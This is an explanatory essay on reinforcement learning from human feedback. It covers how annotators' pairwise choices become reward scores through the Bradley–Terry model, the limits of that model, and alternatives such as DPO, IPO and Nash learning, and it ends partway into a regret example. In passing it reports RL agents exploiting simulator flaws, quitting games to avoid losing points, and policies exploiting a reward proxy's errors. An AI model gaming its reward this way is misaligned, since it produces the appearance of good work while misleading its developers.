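# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback as a Model of Human Preference

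## How RLHF turns human judgements into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for behaviour that nobody can write down as a rule, such as answering helpfully or summarising well. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and developers have since used it in many of the leading language models.

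Reinforcement learning is older and more general than RLHF. A system tries things, receives a number called the reward after each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. The rule by which the system picks its outputs or actions is its policy. With a language model, the policy is the model. Normally a designer writes the reward function, the formula that assigns a reward to each action in each situation. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what such a formula would look like for a robot that helps around the house. They also list what happens when designers get the formula wrong, such as agents exploiting flaws in a simulator or quitting a game early to avoid losing points.

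RLHF replaces a hand-written reward formula with a reward model, a network that developers fit to people's judgements and then use to score outputs that nobody has judged. The judgements are usually comparisons in which a person picks the better of two outputs. RLHF treats each choice as evidence of a preference between the two that the person already held.

### One judgement, followed through

In *The Nature of Preferences*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many open language models, describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy couplets about a fish that finds its bowl vast. The other wrote a looser poem, with a line about three-second memories and a hope of fresh flakes. Neither poem is correct in the way that the name of the current US president is correct. Suppose an annotator, someone a developer pays to judge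 outputs for training, sees both poems and picks the looser one.

Both poems come from models that already answer requests. A raw language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of good replies. The early recipe that Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used about 10,000 examples. The rest of the process starts from this fine-tuned model.

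Annotators often judge responses to prompts that somebody else wrote, so they lack much of the context. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had its annotators rank outputs on prompts that its customers had submitted. An annotator ranking poems about a goldfish doesn't learn whether the customer wanted one for a toddler or for a poetry magazine. Customers judging the outputs themselves would have that context, but they might favour answers that flatter them, as people tend to do. Lambert lists the choice between annotators and customers as an open question.

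Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that developers generally give annotators detailed instructions on which styles and values to prioritise. An annotator's choice therefore reflects both their own preferences and their interpretation of the instructions. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional annotators actually follow their own preferences or the instructions. The recorded choice can't answer this because it looks the same either way.

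The strength of an annotator's preference is also commonly lost. Many interfaces record it, for example on a five-point scale running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces someone who finds the poems equally good to lean one way. But developers commonly reduce the graded answer to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training, as Lambert reports of the early work with the eight-point scale. Weak and strong preferences then get the same label. Some interfaces also let annotators write notes, but the standard training objective uses only the pair and the winner, so it leaves out any reasons they give.

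Each judgement is recorded as a single bit showing which of two texts was chosen for a given prompt. The developer gathers many thousands of these comparisons and fits the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the chosen text in each pair scores above the rejected one, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between the two scores into a probability of choice. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts.

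The reward model's input is the prompt and the output, with no information about the annotator. If one annotator likes loose verse and another likes couplets, their choices push the same score in opposite directions, and it settles somewhere between. Lambert and colleagues cite agreement between people and reward models of roughly 60 to 75%, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some presumably comes from differences in taste, but a single score can't separate the two. The standard fit also treats every comparison as independent, even an annotator's two-hundredth of the day, although long sessions may well shift what people favour.

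In exchange the developer gets something no team of annotators could supply, a score for any text at any moment. That makes the last stage possible. The policy receives a prompt and produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The goal is usually

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

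Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the output that the policy π produces, and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over outputs have moved from those of π_ref, and the developer sets β to control how heavily that movement is penalized. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less freedom to raise the score. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for how people would judge the output, and a policy that is optimized hard against a proxy ends up exploiting the proxy's errors.

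The score covers the whole output, so it doesn't show which line of the poem raised or lowered it. In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, so the score doesn't reflect whether the customer still liked the poem the next day.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components, so it makes the same assumption about what an annotator's choice represents.

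### Costs, rewards and preferences

RLHF combines methods from fields that had little to do with one another, and Lambert and colleagues argue that each field contributed its own idea of what the reward represents.

In control engineering, the number being optimized is a cost. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can define the cost as the energy it uses, and by that measure one controller is better than another if it uses less.

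The concept of reward comes from the psychology of animal learning, particularly Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" and B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning. In the 1960s, computer scientists adopted this vocabulary and combined it with Richard Bellman's 1957 mathematics for computing long-run payoffs. They treated reward as a fixed function, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same number. The theoretical guarantees of reinforcement learning depend on that stability, as did its famous successes, which were mostly in games with a score.

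Preferences have the longest history. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 held that a person deciding what to do should weigh each good or evil by its probability. Jeremy Bentham thought that everything in life could be measured on one scale, and Frank Ramsey first made the idea quantitative in an essay published in 1931. The utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s seems to justify reward models. It shows that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists added the theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer preferences from choices. Statisticians had meanwhile worked out how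 to derive a scale from pairwise comparisons, and RLHF uses the method in Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 paper.

RLHF converts people's preferences into a number and feeds it to algorithms built for rewards and costs. Lambert and colleagues see problems with this conversion. People's preferences change over time and with how a screen displays the options, and they may not be transitive. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also concerns one person's preferences, while a reward model pools those of many people. Economics has always had dissenters on how to treat preferences. Albert Hirschman pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences, which makes the first-order ones hard to measure. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast suggested that talk of preferences may be less a description than a convenient method for capturing habits, norms and legal constraints indirectly.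 Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choosing something is different from preferring it.

This history doesn't show that the tool fails in its new use, since plenty of mathematics works well far from where it started. But the utility theorem's guarantees depend on conditions that paid annotators judging chatbot replies don't obviously meet. The case for RLHF therefore has to rest on how well it works and on evidence about annotators, rather than on the theorem.

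RLHF's mixed origins also make the word "value" ambiguous. It means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment. Lambert notes that papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them.

### From game clips to chatbots

In early systems, people scored an agent's actions directly. Kaufmann and colleagues recount that in 2011 two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons instead, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning, and that the term RLHF appeared a decade later.

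Most later work cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Non-expert annotators watched pairs of short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the clip they thought better. The agent learned to do well on these tasks with human feedback on only about 0.1% of its interactions with the environment. The team also used about an hour of human time to train new behaviours for which no ready-made score existed. According to the paper, 5,000 labels took roughly five hours (under four seconds per comparison), or $36 at the US minimum wage.

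Atari games are an easier place than conversation to test whether an agent can learn the right goal from comparisons, because they have a built-in score and conversation does not. The researchers withheld the score from the agent, so they could use it to check what the agent had learned.

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, first on narrow tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) extended it to general assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 to build InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to mostly English prompts, then ranked several outputs for each of a larger set of prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on pairs drawn from these rankings and used about 31,000 further prompts for reinforcement learning.

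The main result was that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This persuaded the industry, but the measure was again human preference between outputs, the same kind of judgement that had supplied the training signal. The comparison shows that the method produces more of what annotators pick, but not whether what they pick is what anyone should want from an assistant. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

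### Human judgements in late 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods for training a language model after its first, text-predicting phase. In the edition of his textbook dated 11 September 2026, Lambert divides this later training into three kinds. Fine-tuning on example replies teaches format. Preference training, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and the qualities of an answer that are hard to quantify. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check the output, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. It needs no reward model or annotator's opinion, and it has taken up a fast-growing share of the computing budget. The kinds can also be combined, as in the last stage of training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

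The goldfish poem has no correct answer to check, but the judge doesn't have to be human. Developers now often use another AI model to make the comparison, sometimes giving it written principles to apply. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. (In 2017, a human comparison of two game clips cost about a cent.) His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but share the same bias. Academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones on many tests, and some studies get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

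Yet the frontier laboratories, on his account, still pay for human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage. A small contract is worth about $500,000, and the data are delivered over about six weeks. The laboratories also collect feedback through consumer products, by showing users two replies side by side or offering a thumbs-up button. It is hard to judge how much of an advantage the data provide, because the laboratories publish little about them and a company's willingness to pay is weak evidence of what they add. Still, the laboratories were plainly using human preference data in September 2026, as one ingredient among several.

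Using an AI judge changes only who makes the comparison. The judge still picks between A and B, and the usual pipeline still fits a reward model to the picks and trains a policy on its scores. As a way of finding out what people want, this process depends on three claims: that people have preferences over outputs, that a reward function can represent those preferences, and that comparisons reveal them. Each claim can fail separately. An annotator comparing two goldfish poems may have had no preference until she was asked for one. Her preference may depend on who the poem is for, so a single score for each poem can't represent it. Or she may prefer one poem but choose the other because the guidance favoured rhyme.

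## From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Developers need to turn annotators' choices, each a single bit, into reward scores. RLHF assumes that these choices depend on a latent reward, a numerical function that nobody observes. A preference model is a formula that gives the probability of each choice given the latent reward. Developers use this formula to look for the scores that would make the recorded choices most likely.

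The usual preference model is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt *x* and two outputs A and B, it gives

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Statisticians also use the formula to rank sports teams from their results, and the Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way.

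### Where the formula comes from

The derivation starts from a picture of how someone chooses. Each output has a fixed reward, but a person responds to that reward plus a random error ε, and picks whichever output comes out higher:

$$P(A\succ B)=P(r_A+\varepsilon_A>r_B+\varepsilon_B)=P(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A<r_A-r_B)$$

The probability that a person chooses A over B depends on how the errors are distributed. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) consider two cases in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, their difference follows the logistic distribution and the probability is exactly σ(r_A − r_B). If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the result is a slightly different formula that L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Sun and colleagues say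 the logistic version is popular because it fits better and is easier to work with mathematically, but the work they cite for this is on rating chess players. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model, under particular assumptions about how rewards vary.

The error can represent differences between annotators or randomness in each comparison. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each output and would make the same choice every time, so a 73% win rate means that 73 annotators in 100 pick A. They note that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the act of comparing is random, in which case the same win rate might mean that a single annotator picks A on 73 days out of 100.

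### Fitting scores to choices

Developers fit the reward model by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the output that the annotator chose and *y_l* the one they rejected. The loss for one comparison is 0.69 when the network scores both outputs equally. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen output leads by 1 and rises to 1.31 when it trails by 1. The loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows, so a pair that always goes the same way pulls its two scores apart without limit.

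In sport, the same teams play each other repeatedly. Sun and colleagues give the similar example of a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an output is typically compared with only one other output, once. N outputs then yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The developer sees only that A beat B once, not that A beats B, say, 73% of the time.

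The network makes up for this by giving similar texts similar scores, so it effectively estimates a pair's win rate from many pairs that resemble it. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a network trained this way recovers the true gaps in reward. They assume that a true reward exists and that it varies smoothly with the network's representation of the text. Their result also works best for comparisons between outputs of similar quality, because the size of a gap is hard to estimate when one side nearly always wins.

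### A chain and a circle

Suppose annotators compare three poems, A, B and C, and judge each pair many times. A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. The odds in each case are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.0. A's reward is therefore about 2.0 above C's, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. (Thurstone's formula gives 89%, so the assumed shape of the errors hardly matters here.) If annotators actually pick A over C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards can match all three percentages.

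Suppose instead that the choices are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. No scores can fit these choices, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three poems the same score, because each poem wins 73% of one match-up and 27% of the other. The fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair, which is the same prediction it would make if people were indifferent, even though their choices follow a strong and regular pattern.

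The error can't be detected from the loss alone, which settles at 0.69 per comparison, the same value as if the annotators had chosen by coin toss. A model that could give each pair its own probability would reach 0.58.

Unequal sampling makes the problem worse. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward depends on which outputs were compared. Suppose that A–B and B–C each come up ten times as often as C–A. The best fit puts A about 0.73 above B and B about 0.73 above C, so it predicts that A beats C 81% of the time, when A actually loses to C 73% of the time. This apparently clear ranking comes entirely from how often each pair was sampled.

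### What the formula builds in

The model scores every output for a prompt on a single scale. If one poem is funnier than another but scans worse, each poem's score still has to combine both qualities into a single number.

Because the Bradley–Terry model scores all options on a single scale, its preferences are transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The model goes further than ordinary transitivity by also determining how often A beats C. The odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C.

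The model also assumes that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what other options are available. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of a choice rule associated with the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, which Sun and colleagues identify as the original motivation for using the formula in RLHF. Under that rule, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility (here *e* raised to its reward). Suppose annotators split evenly between a loose poem and a rhymed one, and the developer adds a near-copy of the rhymed poem. The rule now gives each poem a third of the choices. It seems more likely that the loose poem would keep its half and the two rhymed poems would share the other. Pairwise comparisons mostly hide this problem, but it appears when annotators rank several outputs at once and the developer uses the many-option version of the formula.

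Finally, the model infers the strength of a preference from how often annotators choose each output. If 99% of annotators prefer the version of an answer without a typo, the gap in scores is 4.6. If they split 60 to 40 over whether a frank or a soothing answer about a medical symptom is better, the gap is 0.4. The typo then counts more than ten times as much as the frankness, even if the annotators all care about the medical answer and not about the typo. The formula is reasonable when people disagree because the outputs are close in quality. But when they disagree because the question is hard or their values differ, frequency is a poor measure of how much the choice matters.

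### Do preferences run in circles?

The preference-learning survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that human preferences do form cycles, because different attributes can decide different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B because it is funnier, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it rhymes better. Munos and colleagues more cautiously call it a long-standing research question whether individuals have intransitive preferences, citing Tversky (1969) and Klimenko (2015).

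The absence of cycles in the data developers usually collect is no evidence that annotators' preferences are transitive. Finding a cycle requires comparing at least three outputs with one another, which is impossible if each output appears in only one comparison. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several outputs at once, but a ranking can't contain a cycle, whatever the annotator would have chosen for each pair separately.

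Pooled choices can form a cycle even when each annotator's choices are consistent. If a third of annotators rank three poems A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. If three people each rank three outputs at random, majority votes form a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible cases (5.6%), and people with similar tastes would presumably produce fewer cycles.

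Circular preferences are a good test of what the formula can represent, but annotators don't usually show them. The usual mismatch is probably milder, with win rates that rank the responses consistently but odds that don't multiply along the chain as the formula requires.

### Scores without a zero

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for one prompt does not change them. Scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73% win rate, and so do scores of 102 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ only by an amount *f(x)* that depends on the prompt, not the reply. They also lead to the same trained policy, because adding *f(x)* to every reply's score gives no reply an advantage over another.

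This is a limit on identifiability, meaning whether the data could in principle single out one latent reward. It is harmless for training, but it matters to anyone who wants to read rewards as values. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't mean that the first customer got the better answer. A high score doesn't mean that an output is good, either. Two terrible answers can be 1 apart just as two excellent ones can, and an annotator who thinks that neither poem should go to the customer can't say so in a comparison. Zero isn't a neutral point either. Developers often shift the scores to average zero over the dataset, and a negative score then means only "below average for this data".

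The unit of the scale also has little to do with benefit. The formula measures each gap against the size of the errors, so the same difference in quality gets a larger gap when people judge more consistently. (Boltzmann rationality, a common assumption about human choice, makes this explicit with a consistency parameter.)

Sun and colleagues suggest comparing outputs that answer different prompts, which would link the prompts' scales. In their simulations this produced better reward models, especially when two answers to the same prompt were too similar for a comparison to be informative. But the annotator in these simulations was itself a reward model, which can score any output, whereas a person may be unable to say whether a poem about a goldfish is better than a recipe for lentil soup.

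### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, works because of this freedom to add a constant. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

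The best policy takes each output's probability under the starting model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z(x)* rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, which is far too expensive. But the equation can also express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

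The troublesome last term depends only on the prompt. It is therefore a constant of the kind that the Bradley–Terry model ignores, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. That leaves a loss with nothing in it but the policy and the starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

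This is the reward-model loss with a different expression for the reward. An output's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as standard RLHF at tasks such as summarising and single-turn dialogue.

DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it fails on the circle of poems in the same way. With equal sampling, the best fit gives all three poems the same implicit reward, so their relative probabilities remain the same as in the starting model.

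### Identity preference optimisation

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, separate two approximations in RLHF. It replaces preferences between pairs with a reward for each output, and it trusts the reward model on outputs unlike those in its training data. As Raheja and Pochhi note, DPO escapes only the approximation about the reward model's reach. To deal with both, Azar and colleagues write a more general objective:

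$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy produces *y*, a fixed comparison policy produces *y′*, and *p* is the probability that a person prefers *y*. The function Ψ determines the value of a given win probability, and τ has the same role as β. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective becomes that of RLHF and DPO, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) summarises the result. This is because, under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that *y* beats *y′* equal the difference in their rewards.

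Log-odds grow without bound as a win rate approaches 100%. Going from a 50% to a 60% win rate adds 0.41 to them, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. When each pair is compared only once, the winner's observed win rate is 100%, which implies an infinite difference in reward. No finite penalty can offset that, so DPO can push a rejected output's probability towards zero whatever value of β the developer chose. A separate reward model normally limits this effect, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes DPO's weakness partly to the removal of that model.

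Identity preference optimisation (IPO) lets Ψ be the identity function, which means that a win probability is worth exactly itself and a certain win is worth 1. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}$$

Training now stops at a fixed lead of 1/(2τ) over the starting model, and this target is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that a uniform target amplifies the signal from nearly tied pairs and dampens it for pairs with a clear winner. The loss also controls only the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that each output's own probability can still move far from where it started.

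*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with allowing non-transitive preferences. This is true in the limited sense that IPO doesn't require win rates to fit a Bradley–Terry scale, but it still gives each output a single number. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes that number as the average probability that the output beats one drawn from the starting model. The score is therefore an average win rate that depends on how often the starting model writes each output. In the circle, if the starting model writes the three poems equally often, each scores exactly 50%, and the scores again don't show the circle. If the starting model mostly writes B, A scores highest because A beats B.

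### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues go further and give up the single score. They train a network that takes two outputs together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Such a network can represent a circle without difficulty. Since there is no longer a highest score to aim for, they look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

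$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player submits an output and the preferred output wins. The solution, which Kaufmann and colleagues also call a von Neumann winner, wins at least half the time against any other policy. For the circle of poems, the solution is to produce each poem a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

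Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one of the three possible comparisons among three answers. When the groups are equal in size, the pooled preferences form a cycle in which each answer is preferred to the next 67% of the time. If one group shrinks slightly, to 32.3% against 33.8% for each of the others, one answer gains a marginally higher Bradley–Terry score, and a policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty produces that answer every time. If that group is slightly larger than the others instead, the policy always produces a different answer. The Nash policy barely changes, producing two answers about 33.8% of the time each and the third 32.3%.

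They think the mixture better reflects human diversity. It is more stable, but a customer still gets one answer drawn at random, which may not be what similar people would pick.

The method requires more than a change of formula. A pairwise network cannot score an output on its own, so training needs an opponent to generate rival outputs. In the simplest arrangement, the policy plays against itself. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this converges, but finds a possible weakness in its stability and adds a procedure to address it. The evidence that Munos and colleagues offer from language models is also narrow, since it comes from a summarising task judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large.

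Nash learning also works with averages. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that it can't distinguish between two policies with the same average win rate when only one of them occasionally produces something catastrophic. They propose a version that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and report better results on safety without a significant loss in overall win rate.

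### A loss that only has to rank

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the exact probabilities. If they are right, much of this matters less. A reward model has to put outputs in the right order, and any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the best output first. They call this property order consistency. On their account, the Bradley–Terry loss is one convenient way to get it, and another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single output whether it won its comparison.

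They tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs, using three language models with and without fine-tuning, and two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models stood in for annotators, with error rates between 5% and 38%. To test each new reward model, they had a language model write 500 outputs and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, which did best only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These results support the claim that the Bradley–Terry formula isn't essential.

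Picking the best of 500, however, uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the gaps between them. If three outputs are equally likely under the starting model and β is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to a policy that produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order, but the policy produces the top output more than 99.9% of the time.

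Munos and colleagues also show that people can prefer the policy with the lower average score, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's outputs always score 0, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average, 1.2, but people would prefer its output in only about 42% of comparisons.

Direct methods can also fail to rank answers correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows why for IPO, which trains the policy to raise the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed factor relative to the starting model. If the starting model makes the rejected answer 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and the factor is 2.7, a perfectly trained policy still makes the rejected answer about 7 times as probable.

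The theoretical guarantee for order consistency is also demanding. Sun and colleagues derive it for a model that agrees with more than 85% of annotators' labels, while Lambert and colleagues cite 60 to 75% for reward models. Low agreement doesn't by itself refute the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues calculate that even when every assumption holds, annotators will label only about 67% of pairs correctly if the outputs for a prompt differ in quality about as much as the annotators' judgements are noisy.

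The defence works best against objections to the shape of the curve. It does not address cyclic preferences, because it assumes there is a true order for the scores to match. The simulated annotators derived their labels from a reward model's scores plus noise, so their underlying preferences could never form a cycle.

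## What the model assumes about how a person chooses

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap in reward into a probability of choice. Learning what people want from their choices also takes a claim about people, namely that reward drives what they pick, and that they pick the better option more reliably when it is better by more. Researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. A Boltzmann-rational person facing a set of options *C* picks option *c* with probability

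$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

Here λ is the consistency parameter. Most papers write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. At λ = 0 the person picks at random. If one of two outputs has a reward 1 higher than the other, the person picks it 52% of the time at λ = 0.1, 73% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options and λ fixed at 1.

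The parameter λ also determines how much a developer should infer from one choice. Suppose she knows that a customer's values for a loose poem and a rhymed one differ by 1, and thinks he is equally likely to value either one more. If he picks the loose poem, she should be 95% sure that he values it more at λ = 3, but only about 52% sure at λ = 0.1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person settles for "good enough" and on average gets within some margin of the best reward. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the least further assumption. A wider margin gives a lower λ. The formula is therefore a sensible default for a developer who knows nothing else about people's mistakes, but the derivation isn't evidence that people make mistakes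 this way. The formula implies that two outputs with equal reward are equally likely to be chosen, whatever their length or position on the screen, so no value of λ describes an annotator who is drawn to long answers without valuing length.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to many kinds of behaviour besides comparisons. They call a piece of behaviour a reward-rational choice if a developer can model it as a roughly reward-maximising pick from a set of options. The developer has to specify what the person could have done instead and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour.

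When someone compares two outputs, the options are plainly the two on the screen. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have performed it. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the path the robot would follow if it smoothly absorbed that push. Someone who switches a robot off is choosing between letting it do what it was about to do and making it stand still. Shoes lined up by a door are also evidence of a preference, because someone took the trouble to arrange them.

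On this reading, a demonstration rules out more candidate reward functions than a comparison does, because the person chose it over far more alternatives. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning the reward estimate.

The framework's weak point is its need to specify the alternatives a person chose from. InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers as well as ranking outputs, and the framework would treat each written answer as a choice from every text the contractor could have produced. But a contractor who writes the first decent goldfish poem that occurs to her hasn't rejected the better poems she never thought of. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can get such an unobserved set of alternatives wrong and so infer the wrong reward. Comparisons have the advantage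 of avoiding this particular problem.

### Partial return and regret

An annotator comparing two poems sees both in full. In the robot and game tasks where RLHF began, she compares two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and the task continues after each one ends. So the developer has to decide which property of the segments she bases her choice on.

The usual answer is partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the segment:

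$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A} r_t-\sum_{t\in B} r_t\Big)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions:

$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_{t\in A}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big)$$

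*V\*(s)* is the highest total reward that can be expected from situation *s* onwards. *Q\*(s, a)* is the expected total reward for taking action *a* now and making the best decisions afterwards. A perfect decision has zero regret, and every mistake adds to the total regret.

For example, a van on a grid might lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching a goal five moves away. The best possible total from the start is 45. In one segment, the van moves two squares away from the goal and picks up a coin, while in the other it moves two squares towards the goal.

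| Segment | Collected so far | Best still to come | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with the coin | −1 | 43 | 42 | 3 |
| Towards the goal | −2 | 47 | 45 | 0 |

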